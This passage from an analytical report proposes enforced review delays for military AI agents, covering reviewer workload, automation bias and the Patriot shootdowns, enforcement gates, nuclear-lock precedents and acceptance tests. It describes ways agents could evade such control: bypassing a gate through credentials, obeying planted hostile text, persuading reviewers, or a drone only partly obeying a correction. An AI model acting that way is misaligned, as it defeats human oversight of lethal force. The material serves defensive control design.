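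Lu and colleagues cite a study of radiologists that shows how different such curves can be. After looking at an X-ray for a quarter of a second, the radiologists detected 70% of obvious cancers but only 30% of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98% and 74%. A reviewer might notice at a glance that an agent has targeted a hospital, but still not notice after an hour that a satellite has a second role. The people running rehearsals should therefore plant both obvious and subtle errors, and record how many the reviewers find and when.

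*SecODD* (2026), a proposal for controlling autonomous cyber defence, includes a similar measure, the probability that a qualified person overrides the system within a set time. It estimates this from records of who acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was working and who was on call. A force could collect those records easily, but they would mostly show whether someone was able to intervene. To estimate d(*w*), the force would also need to know whether that person recognised the error.

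Given this guesswork, the formula is more useful for testing a proposed length than for calculating one. Suppose a commander wants to cut the 32-minute window to five minutes. With the same curves, the cut makes sense only if the expected harm from errors, relative to the value of acting, is about fifteen times smaller than in the example. The commander can then explain whether the agent makes fewer mistakes, its mistakes do less damage, or the action is worth more.

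### How many proposals a reviewer can handle

Even a well-chosen length fails if the reviewer has too many proposals. At five seconds each, twelve proposals a minute take up all of one person's time. If proposals arrive at random, they start to queue at lower rates than that. In the standard formula for such a queue, the average wait is *ρs*/(2(1 − *ρ*)), where *s* is the time each review takes and *ρ* is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is 7.5 seconds at nine proposals a minute and 27.5 seconds at eleven.

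A queue like this can make a minimum delay ineffective. If the clock starts when a proposal reaches the reviewer's screen, the five seconds may run out while the reviewer is still dealing with earlier proposals, and the reviewer can then approve an attack immediately after opening it. The clock should start when the reviewer opens the proposal.

Review quality may suffer too. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), people review requests less well when requests come too often or leave too little time. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports similar doubts from a congressional hearing in September. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She said AI had cut the time for some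 decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

A small change in the agent's accuracy can also greatly change the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each system to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A force that updates its agent might therefore need noticeably more or fewer reviewers, even if the agent's test scores hardly change.

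For domain crossings, the scarcest person may be the intelligence officer, who spends eight minutes on each flagged proposal in the step-by-step example. The more sensitive classifier in the earlier example flagged 68 of every 1,000 proposals, which would take about nine hours to check. If the agents made those 1,000 proposals during a four-hour battle, the force would need at least three intelligence officers to keep up. With the stricter setting, which flags about 26, one officer could just manage, but the classifier would miss more crossings.

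## Making the review a real decision

A long window does not by itself prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that this bias can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, but say that training, design and procedures can reduce it. In 2003, for example, a pause that US Army commanders had added after one accident failed to prevent the next.

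### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017) describes both cases in *Patriot Wars*. He is an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s and assessed the accidents for the Army.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a crew could accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army gained great confidence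 in it. Hawley urged caution in a 1992 paper, with little effect.

In the first accident, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. Hawley says they acted as the Army had trained them to, in units where people widely believed the system was reliable.

Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode,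 and the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found none, and hit the F-18.

The standby arrangement created a delay but did not require anyone to make a decision during it. Nobody had to say what the target was or how they knew, and the order that ended the pause also fired the missile. The frigate's cyberattack could go wrong in the same way if an officer accidentally launched it by pressing "prepare". Opening a proposal, extending the window or preparing the attack should therefore never launch it. Launching should require a separate approval on a screen that states what will happen next.

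An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias. He blames short training based on rote drills and a command climate that discouraged doubt. Ding (2024) puts more weight on the software development choices of senior procurement officials and contractors. He considers those choices central to the accidents, though he does not deny that people made mistakes. The F-18 case partly supports both views, since a better-trained director might have remembered the mode and better software could have prompted him to confirm the shot.

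The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers this an improvement but reports that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Warning operators that the system can be wrong is apparently not enough if they rarely practise spotting its errors.

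### Experiments on machine advice

Time pressure seems to make people turn to automation. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked participants to assign Tomahawk missiles to missions, and analysed results from 16 of them, mostly MIT students. Participants had five minutes, and could build the plan by hand or call up a computer-generated one, which obeyed the fixed rules but was usually not the best available. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left, so participants had to replan.

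The odds of using the automation were about twice as high in that scenario, although with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4. Overall performance did not change significantly. Relying on the computer was not always a mistake, since the best result under pressure came from someone who accepted its plan and then improved it by reassigning two missiles. Others said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

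Mary Cummings, one of the experimenters, had argued in 2004 against high levels of automation in time-critical command and control, because no decision aid is perfectly reliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites that paper to support its claim that operators check less as time runs out. The Tomahawk experiment is only weak evidence for the claim, because it measured how often people asked for help, and a person who asks for a plan may still check it.

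*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on how often people change their minds after advice. The participants were about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They first practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with feedback after each attempt. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft. After most answers, they received a suggestion from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

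Respondents switched their answers 23% of the time. Some of those switches corrected a mistake and some followed a human's advice, so the figure is not a rate of automation bias. It also doesn't measure how persuasive the advice was when it contradicted the respondent, because the advice must often have agreed with the first answer and left no reason to switch.

Respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Respondents who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who identified none correctly. Moderate familiarity with AI may therefore be a poor qualification for a reviewer, though members of the public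 identifying aircraft in seconds are in a very different position from officers assessing a cyberattack.

### Waiting for the advice, or answering first

Everyone in that survey answered before seeing the advice, so it can't show whether answering first helps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this more directly in a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it, or give their own answer first. These obstacles made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, though some still did, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that were most effective at this.

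Answering first also has a drawback. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing early seems to make people stick to their own view, which helps only if that view is good.

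Neither experiment tested an agent that can write a persuasive case for its own proposal. Also, the participants who had to wait did so before they saw the machine's answer, whereas a deliberation window normally starts when the reviewer receives it. An extra ten minutes with a recommendation might only make it more familiar. For reviewers to get the benefit of answering first, the system has to withhold something, such as the agent's confidence score and its argument, until they have assessed the evidence.

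### Targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran made the quality of human review a public issue in the United States. According to press reports cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, US forces used Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven Smart System, and AI-assisted targeting let them strike more targets more quickly. On 11 March, a group of senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, asking for answers about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. Their letter is not an official finding about what caused the strike.

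Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further, arguing that the speed and volume that make such targeting useful also weaken human oversight, and that it is unclear whether analysts could properly assess the recommendations. Witnesses at the September congressional hearing covered by Military Times similarly argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. These concerns are plausible, but an error during a campaign that used AI does not show that the AI caused it, since a wrong strike can also come from an outdated map or an analyst's mistake.

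To settle the argument about a particular strike, investigators would need to know what the software proposed, what evidence the analysts saw and what they checked. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) call for auditability at every stage of targeting, from developing the target to assessing the strike afterwards. They also want people to keep the authority to question or override a recommendation when time is short. A commander's statement that a human approved the attack does not show that the process can be audited or that the person had that authority.

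### A review procedure

The suggested procedure below applies these lessons to the frigate, whose agent has proposed a cyberattack on the coastal radar. A force would need to test the procedure in rehearsals before relying on it.

The review begins with a plain statement of the proposed crossing. For the frigate, it might read: "This attack would act through cyberspace on a target on land. Current orders cover fighting at sea and in the air above it. If approved, the attack will start immediately and cannot be recalled." A warning like the one in the last sentence could have helped the tactical director in the F-18 case. The enforcement point should generate the sentences about orders and consequences, because the agent may have misunderstood both.

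The screen next shows the evidence, with its age and source. For example, it might show that the ship detected the radar's signal 40 seconds ago, that the latest image of the site is three days old, and that the agent inferred a link between the radar and the missile battery from the timing of the launches, though nobody has observed one. Separating observations from inferences shows the reviewer which claim to question. Old information still needs to be refreshed before the decision, even if its age is displayed.

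The reviewer then asks for a check from a source the agent did not use. Agreement among sources can mislead, as Ramos (2026) recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In 2009 he was leading a US Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. The intercepts may not have shown who was moving at that spot, and the snipers and gunners who saw the movement already had reason to expect an enemy.

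The wording of the request can protect the check from the same problem. If the frigate's staff ask an intelligence officer to confirm that the radar guides the missiles, they have supplied the answer they want. If they ask what the radar does and who else uses it, the officer has to form their own view. A second AI model reading the same sensor data does not count as an independent source, and two reports based on one satellite image count as only one source.

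While the intelligence officer works, the reviewer writes down how the opponent is likely to interpret the attack, for example by drafting the message that the opponent's local commander would send to the capital. It might read "They have hacked one of our radars" or "They have blinded our coast, and an air raid may follow." The reviewer can't know which message the commander would send, but if the more alarming one is plausible, the reviewer has a reason to warn the opponent, limit the attack or reject it. With the same exercise, the Chinese players in the RAND game might have foreseen that their one-ship blockade would confuse the Americans.

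The reviewer also considers a reversible alternative. The convoy could turn away from the coast for an hour, which would use time and fuel but would not affect the opponent's territory. The agent should have to submit at least one option that stays within current orders and state its drawbacks. An agent built to get its proposals approved might offer a poor alternative to make the cyberattack look better, so the reviewer should be able to add options and ask for a comparison.

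Finally, the system accepts a decision only after the reviewer has recorded the reason for it. The reason should be one that an investigator can check, such as "Approved because the intelligence cell confirms that the radar guides the battery and has no civilian users." "Concur" is not enough. Approval and rejection should take the same amount of typing, because a tired officer will tend to approve if approval takes one click and rejection takes a paragraph.

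Most of this fits within the 19-minute review worked out earlier, because the reviewer can think about the opponent and the alternatives during the eight-minute intelligence check. The greater danger is that reviewers will follow the procedure by rote, pasting the same phrases into every record. The Army's board criticised Patriot training for its rote drills, and people can fill in forms the same way. Supervisors could check for this by reading a sample of the recorded reasons and seeing whether reviewers ever reject anything.

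### Who should review, and when a second person helps

Besides authority in the new domain, the reviewer needs some distance from the fight. An officer ashore who is responsible for cyber operations is better placed than a captain whose ship is under fire, provided the communications link holds. Distance reduces the pressure to approve but does not remove it, because if a missile hits the convoy after a rejection, people will ask who stopped the cyberattack. Senior commanders therefore have to treat a well-reasoned rejection as an ordinary result, and say so before the operation starts.

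Hawley doubts that people can watch an automated system for long periods and step in at the right moment. The general who asked for his assessment described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A deliberation window holds the action, and an alert calls the reviewer when the agent proposes to cross a domain boundary, so they don't have to watch constantly. The reviewer still arrives knowing little about the situation and needs enough expertise to catch up.

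Hawley thinks such expertise comes from hands-on practice with difficult cases, and he complains that the Army moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become proficient. So reviewers should stay in the role for years and practise on proposals whose faults the trainers know. They should do some of that practice without the agent's advice, to learn how good their own judgement is. Horowitz and Kahn's practice results suggest that this could make reviewers less easily swayed, but Horowitz and Kahn also cite research in which overconfident people unfairly rejected a machine's advice. The exercises should therefore include sound proposals that look suspicious.

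A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers have different information. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 of every 100 faulty proposals. If they judge independently and either can reject a proposal, both should miss only nine. But suppose 20 of the 100 rest on false data that both reviewers see on the same screen and neither can detect. Each reviewer still misses 30, made up of those 20 and ten of the other 80, but the pair now misses about 21, so the second reviewer provides less than half the benefit.

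A second reviewer also blocks more sound proposals. If each reviewer rejects 10% of them, the two together reject about 19%. Those extra rejections are easier to justify when the proposed action would black out a city than when it would briefly interrupt a supply network.

If a force uses two reviewers, the second should decide before seeing the first one's decision. Otherwise the second signature may only show that a junior officer agreed with a senior one. If the two disagree, the system should keep the action on hold while they compare reasons. A third person could settle the disagreement, but only if that person has time to read the evidence.

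### When nobody decides

Sometimes the window ends without an answer because the link failed, the reviewer had other cases waiting, or two officers each thought the other was handling it. The outcome then depends on the expiry default, and each of the three possible defaults tends to fail in a different way.

| Expiry default | Typical failure | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The force loses a sound action, or the agent repeats its proposal until someone gives in | Allow one short extension, and require new evidence for a repeat |
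| Hold | Someone approves the action after the situation has changed | Refresh the evidence, restart the review and set a final expiry time |
| Carry out | An absent or overloaded reviewer counts as a consenting one | Reserve it for actions that commanders have approved in advance |

In automatic mode, Patriot fired by default unless an operator stopped it. Putting the launchers on standby worked something like a hold, but taking them off standby restored that default. A hold is safe only if lifting it returns the proposed action to a reviewer.

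The hypothetical example used to calculate the window's length also gives a rough test for whether to cancel or carry out unanswered proposals. Because an error there did 100 times as much harm as a correct action did good, carrying them out is better only if fewer than about one in 100 is an error. The agent in that example was wrong about twice as often, so cancelling is better, even before counting the value the action loses during the wait. Treating silence as consent would be reasonable only if an agent were very reliable or its mistakes were fairly harmless.

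An opponent may also learn which default a force uses. If unanswered proposals go ahead, jamming the link to the reviewer removes human control when the situation is most confused. If they lapse, the same jamming blocks the cyberattack and leaves the radar working. The frigate could suffer badly in that case, but its captain can still shoot down incoming missiles and turn the convoy away, because those actions don't need the reviewer's approval.

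## Enforcing the delay in software, hardware and command

A deliberation window works only if the frigate's agent cannot bypass the enforcement point, the component outside the agent that must release the cyberattack. Engineers have described many such controls for commercial AI agents. The military versions proposed by Braga and colleagues and by Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, are still only concepts.

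### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose the window for a cyberattack on the coastal radar is 25 minutes. The agent fills in a form that names the action, the target and its owner, the means, the expected effects and the order it relies on. The agent has no command that starts the attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which a language model chooses from a fixed list of actions, a separate program decides whether to allow each one, and a trusted adapter turns the permitted ones into real commands.

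The enforcement point checks the attack described in the form against the captain's orders and the list of protected targets. This check should be an ordinary program with fixed rules, so that the same form always gives the same result. A classifier can add to what this check flags but can't overrule it.

The attack crosses a domain boundary, so the enforcement point gives the form a number and sends it to the reviewer. If the reviewer opens it at 14:00, the hold lasts until 14:25. During the hold, the agent can withdraw the proposal but can't edit it, because a new target or method would need a new window.

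At 14:19 the reviewer approves the attack on a separate device, which adds a digital signature that the agent cannot produce. The approval applies only to that form and expires at 14:35, so nobody can use it for another target or save it for the next day. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, likewise lets the agent request an action but not change the rules or issue approvals.

At 14:25 the enforcement point checks that the signature is genuine, that the captain's orders still apply and that the target is the one the reviewer approved. A network address can pass from one computer to another within minutes, so an attack on the right address could hit the wrong machine. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called ZTAC that identifies the target before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks at the time of use that the operation reaches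 that target.

The enforcement point also marks the approval as used before it sends the command, so if the cyberattack fails, the agent has to ask for approval again. *ToolFence* (2026) reserves each permitted use in this way, and *Agenra* counts an attempt against the limit even if nobody knows whether it worked.

The system logs each step, including any refusal. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires a signed entry for every decision. Each entry can also contain a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. Someone with full control of the ship's computers could still recalculate all the codes, so the ship should regularly send the latest one ashore for comparison.

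### Why the agent can't enforce its own delay

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its agent reads the rules before each important action, reasons about them, and then proceeds, corrects itself or refers the matter to a person. The paper argues that an agent that understands a rule's purpose can apply it to cases its drafters never imagined, as a good employee would.

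They tested this on software that manages a supermarket chain's supplies, running each of four scenarios ten times. The agent decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. One error involved a $45,000 purchase order, which needed a manager's approval because it exceeded $10,000. The agent referred the order to a manager in nine of the ten runs. A line of ordinary code comparing the two amounts would have done so every time.

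Bandara and colleagues report that all 19 of the agent's referrals were justified. That figure doesn't count orders that should have gone to a manager but didn't, which is the kind of error a deliberation window has to prevent. They concede that the agent can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that hostile text might lead it to break a rule. They recommend a fixed-rule layer as a backup where certainty is essential. In a war, some of the text the agent reads will come from the opponent. A file planted on the radar's network could contain a false notice that the fleet commander had suspended all waiting periods, and an agent that enforced its own delay might accept the notice as true.

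*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* states as a theorem that if a gate outside the model works correctly and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action. The model can still propose one and write the reviewer a persuasive case for it.

An outside gate also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote, as *Agenra* points out, and it will apply a rule even when the data is false. These limits lend some support to the argument for teaching agents the purpose of rules. An agent that checks itself may make fewer bad proposals, but the delay should not depend on that check.

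The theorem's other condition, that every action passes through the gate, is harder to meet on a real ship. If the agent knows the password for the cyber unit, or can reach it over a maintenance link, it can bypass the gateway. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) applies the old security principle of checking every action at the point of use instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. The enforcement point should hold the passwords and be as close as possible to the equipment that carries out the attack, because a gateway on the frigate can't stop an agent on another ship from launching the same attack.

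### The locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent for a lock close to the weapon is the permissive action link, a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for all American nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

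An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes for a lock: stopping a single disturbed person, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, preventing unauthorised use by troops during a crisis or battle, and making a captured weapon useless. Wiesner expected the available locks to be "probably decisive" against an individual and to deter troops from unauthorised use. Making captured weapons useless would need further work on devices that destroyed the weapon if someone tampered with it.

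He also noted that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, headquarters could give it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready to use as one without a lock. The lock's protection depended on who had the code as well as on the device. An enforcement point would be similarly weak if the frigate's captain kept the reviewer's signing key in the operations room.

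Engineers later placed the lock deep inside the weapon so that nobody could easily wire around it, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A navy could similarly encrypt its cyberattack tools and keep the key ashore, so that an agent that got past the gateway would find only unreadable files. For a jammer, the lock could be a switch in the transmitter's power supply that only the enforcement point can close.

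A permissive action link doesn't impose a wait, because the crew can use the weapon as soon as they enter the code. A deliberation window would therefore need a timer in addition to this approval gate. The link's history also shows that crews may resent even a short delay. According to AMU Edge, a university news site, the former launch officer Bruce Blair claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had once set the launch codes for all its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, supposedly to save time in a retaliatory strike. The Air Force has denied this, but an inspector should still check that nobody has set a window's length to zero.

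American missile submarines had no such lock for decades. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, their crews successfully argued that a lock would be redundant because a launch already needed so many people. A commission recommended one anyway in 1992, and by October 1997 the whole fleet had a control that depends on a message from outside the submarine. The crews' argument was reasonable for submarines, but it would not apply to an agent that can launch a cyberattack on its own.

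Air Force safety rules published by the Federation of American Scientists forbid any one person from holding a combination of codes that would reveal how to launch a nuclear weapon. For the most dangerous crossings, such as jamming a satellite that may serve nuclear forces, two officers could each hold half of the signing key.

### Lost links and faulty clocks

The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires protection against unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon and against "denial of authorized use". An enforcement point can fail in either way, and preventing one failure often makes the other more likely.

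Suppose the reviewer approves the cyberattack at 14:19, learns at 14:22 that a hospital shares the radar's network, and withdraws the approval just after the link to the ship has failed. The ship still has a valid signature and would launch the attack at 14:25. To prevent this, the enforcement point should check the approval with the reviewer's system at 14:25 and cancel the attack unless the system confirms it. As with any window that cancels on expiry, a broken link would then block a justified attack too.

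*Before the Tool Call* likewise refuses an action if the agent's credentials have expired or the rules are unavailable. Wei and Shu agree that stopping in such cases may be safer, but they call it brittle if the force has no fallback. One fallback for the convoy would be a deputy reviewer on another ship within short-range radio contact. That officer would need the same authority and training as the reviewer ashore.

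The timer should use a sealed counter that measures elapsed time rather than rely on the time of day. If the enforcement point got its time from satellite navigation, an opponent who faked the signals could move the clock forward by 20 minutes and end the hold at 14:05. A reviewer who approved the attack at that moment would have no chance to reconsider. A sealed counter can still run fast or stop. With three counters, the enforcement point could release the attack once two had reached 25 minutes, so no single faulty counter could end the hold early or extend it forever.

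A power cut would erase the count or leave a gap in it, so the hold should start again when the power returns. On a damaged ship whose power keeps failing, these restarts could block a justified attack. A small backup battery for the counters would be a cheap precaution.

### Sahoo's control score

The enforcement point must also limit what an agent does over a whole mission. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the main unsolved problems were enforcing rules while agents run and limiting the combined effect of many small actions. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework to address both problems in military agents.

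Sahoo treats human control as something that rises and falls during a mission and can be measured in real time. The framework has six measures, each running from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control), and alerts the commander when one falls too low.

| Measure | What it compares | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | What the operator meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | The change the operator ordered and the change that followed | 0.6 |
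| Belief | The agent's confidence in key assessments and the operator's | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | The irreversible action taken so far and the budget for it | 0.3 |
| Freshness | The time since the operator last confirmed the agent's state and the longest time allowed | 0.5 |
| Swarm | The number of agents that respond and follow orders and the total number | 0.7 |

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six measures, because an average could hide a serious problem. Five perfect measures and one of 0.3 would average 0.88. Taking the minimum gives 0.3, and the framework restricts the agent accordingly.

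| Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue the mission with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more frequent checks and test commands |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | Take reversible actions only, with its budget frozen, and update the operator before starting anything new |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | Protect itself and hold position, with a person authorising each action |
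| Below 0.2 | Follow a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base |

The test commands are small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary orders, so an agent can't pick out the tests and obey only those. If an agent has absorbed false information, the commander can reset the affected beliefs and have the agent rebuild them from approved sources. Sahoo wants software outside the agent to impose the restrictions, for instance by removing tools when the score falls below 0.4.

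The irreversibility budget gives every action a score, ι, from 0 for something fully reversible, such as reading a database, to 1 for something permanent, such as transmitting permission to fire a weapon. The running total after *t* actions is

I_C(*t*) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(a_*t*)

When the total reaches the budget, I_B, which the commander sets, the agent has to stop and ask a person to authorise it again.

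However, the budget also affects the score through the irreversibility measure 1 − I_C/I_B. A drone that has used 2 of a budget of 5 has a measure of 0.6. If it uses any more, its score falls below 0.6 and it can take only reversible actions. One action can add at most 1, so the drone can never use more than 3. It can't reach the limit of 5, or even trigger the alert below 0.3, which requires using more than 3.5.

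The same problem affects the group limit. Sahoo's example gives eight drones a budget of 5 each and a shared budget of 25, but if each stops at 3 or less, together they spend at most 24 and never reach the shared limit. A commander who wanted the freeze to begin after 5 points would have to set each drone's budget at 12.5. It would be clearer to take the budget out of the score, since a drone that has used part of its allowance as planned is not out of control.

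Sahoo illustrates the framework with a hypothetical scenario. Eight drones are watching a river crossing, with a score of 0.92. After 23 minutes, an opponent feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, three accept it, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight may take only reversible actions. Resetting that drone's beliefs raises the score to 0.71, and after 45 minutes it reaches 0.86.

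That recovery doesn't fit the framework's own formula. At 33 minutes the irreversibility measure was 0.71, so 1.45 points of the budget had been spent. A score of 0.86 requires total spending of 0.7 points or less, and the total can't fall. The commander could have added to the budget, but the scenario doesn't mention this. Because Sahoo chose the numbers, the scenario illustrates how the parts are meant to fit together but can't show that they would restore control over real drones.

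Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibrating against real data and that an opponent could exploit them. An opponent could use false data to lower the score, which would stop the drones from acting without any need to attack them. One suggested defence is to keep the thresholds secret and vary them at random within approved ranges. This would make the measures harder to exploit, but it would also make it harder for the commander to predict when the drones would stop.

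The budget is a useful way to count small steps for a deliberation window, but asking for authorisation again does not guarantee any time to think. The count should also be kept outside the agent. Sahoo would have developers build it into the agent's own tool-use software and asks procurement officials to check that the agent can't bypass it. An enforcement point that already monitors every action could count them more safely.

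### Who is responsible for what

Sahoo divides the work among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) have designers build in the basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and field supervisors override the system when necessary. They accept that human judgement will cause some delay. Neither scheme makes anyone responsible for a minimum waiting time, so a force that adopts a deliberation window will have to assign that duty itself.

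Developers should make sure the agent completes its forms accurately and has no other route to a weapon. A separate team should build the enforcement point, because a developer who misunderstood the orders might repeat the mistake in both the agent and the enforcement point. Procurement officials should write the window's length and its behaviour after a fault into the contract, and refuse equipment that fails its tests.

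Commanders should keep the orders up to date, make sure a reviewer and a deputy are always on duty, and record the reason for every waiver. They should not be able to shorten the window, because they are under the most pressure to act quickly.

Auditors should keep their own copy of the log and compare the settings on each ship with the approved ones. They need to be independent of the command they inspect. Oversight of US nuclear weapons has some of this independence. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), an under secretary approves the nuclear weapons safety rules that the armed services write. An older Department of Defense page describes inspections of military units through the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which is also outside the services.

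If an attack goes ahead without its deliberation window, the log should help show whose work failed. A false entry on the form points to the developers, a missing rule to the people who wrote the requirements, and an out-of-date order to the commander.

### Acceptance tests

Before accepting the equipment, procurement officials should test whether it catches planted errors, such as a form with the wrong owner for a target, an order that expired an hour earlier, or a genuine approval copied from a different proposal. They could also cut the link or stop a counter in the middle of a hold. Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how often hidden hostile instructions succeed against an agent, and reporting reliability by length of task, because agents become less reliable on longer tasks. The tests should therefore include crossings that an agent reaches only after many harmless steps.

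Missed triggers should be rare, and showing that they are takes many trials. To claim with 95% confidence that the equipment misses under 1% of crossings, a force needs about 300 independent trials without a miss. At a 1% miss rate, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 trials. If one miss occurs, the force needs about 470 trials in all. A claim of under 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

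Good equipment can also fail this test. Equipment with a true miss rate of 0.1% still has about a one-in-four chance of at least one miss in 300 trials. Officials should decide beforehand how many further trials they will allow, or they may be tempted to keep testing until they get a result they like.

The claim also covers only conditions like those in the trials. Testing three hundred versions of the radar attack would reveal little about satellites. If the officials tested six kinds of crossing 50 times each without a miss, the miss rate for any one kind could still be almost 6%. An opponent will look for conditions that the testers left out. A new version of the agent may also describe its actions differently, so each major update requires new trials.

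A release is early if it happens before the required time has passed or without a valid approval. The rules for release are fixed, so even one early release points to a fault that the builders have to find, however many later trials succeed. Running 300 holds of 25 minutes one after another would take 125 hours, so testers can speed up the timer for most of them, but they should run some at normal speed with the same counters the ship will carry.

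Once the equipment is in service, auditors should count waivers as well as faults. If a commander waived 30 of a ship's 40 windows, the delay applied to only a quarter of its crossings, even if the equipment passed every test.

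## Protecting defence and operational tempo

Even a deliberation window that nobody can bypass delays a force, and an opponent with no such rule can use the delay. Critics worry about operational tempo, the rate at which a force observes, decides and acts relative to its opponent. Some of their objections are sound and show which actions the rule should exempt.

### The case against waiting

The side that acts first can keep its opponent reacting. Suppose two forces each need 30 minutes to plan an attack in a new domain, and a rule makes the second force wait another 25 minutes for a review before each launch. In five and a half hours, the first force could launch eleven attacks and the second six. If the second force planned its next attack during each wait, it could launch ten. But each of its plans would be 25 minutes old at launch, and its first attack, which might decide the battle,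 would come 25 minutes late.

Some targets disappear during a wait. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) describe time-sensitive targets, which a force can attack only briefly, in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a study written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from defence companies. A mobile headquarters, for example, might transmit for ten minutes and then drive away, so a 25-minute deliberation window would let it escape.

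However, Tollast and colleagues also explain why attacking quickly can be a mistake. The enemy can broadcast false radio and radar signals, so staff often need a second sensor to confirm a target. They may also have to consult other services about whether to jam a radar or destroy it. For attacks that span several domains, part of the deliberation window would overlap with checks that careful staff already make.

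An opponent can also exploit the rule. It can jam the link to the reviewer so that the proposal lapses. If it knows how long the window is, it can act before it closes, for instance by firing a salvo and moving the radar 20 minutes later.

Tollast and colleagues often heard people in the field argue that Britain's enemies don't feel bound by legal and ethical rules, so slowing British operations to follow them is an unacceptable risk. That argument explains why a delay would be unpopular, but an enemy's conduct doesn't make a rushed attack more useful. Tollast and colleagues point out that American and Israeli forces attacked targets in Iran and Gaza at historic speed and scale, yet neither campaign had produced a clear strategic victory.

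### Evidence from Ukraine

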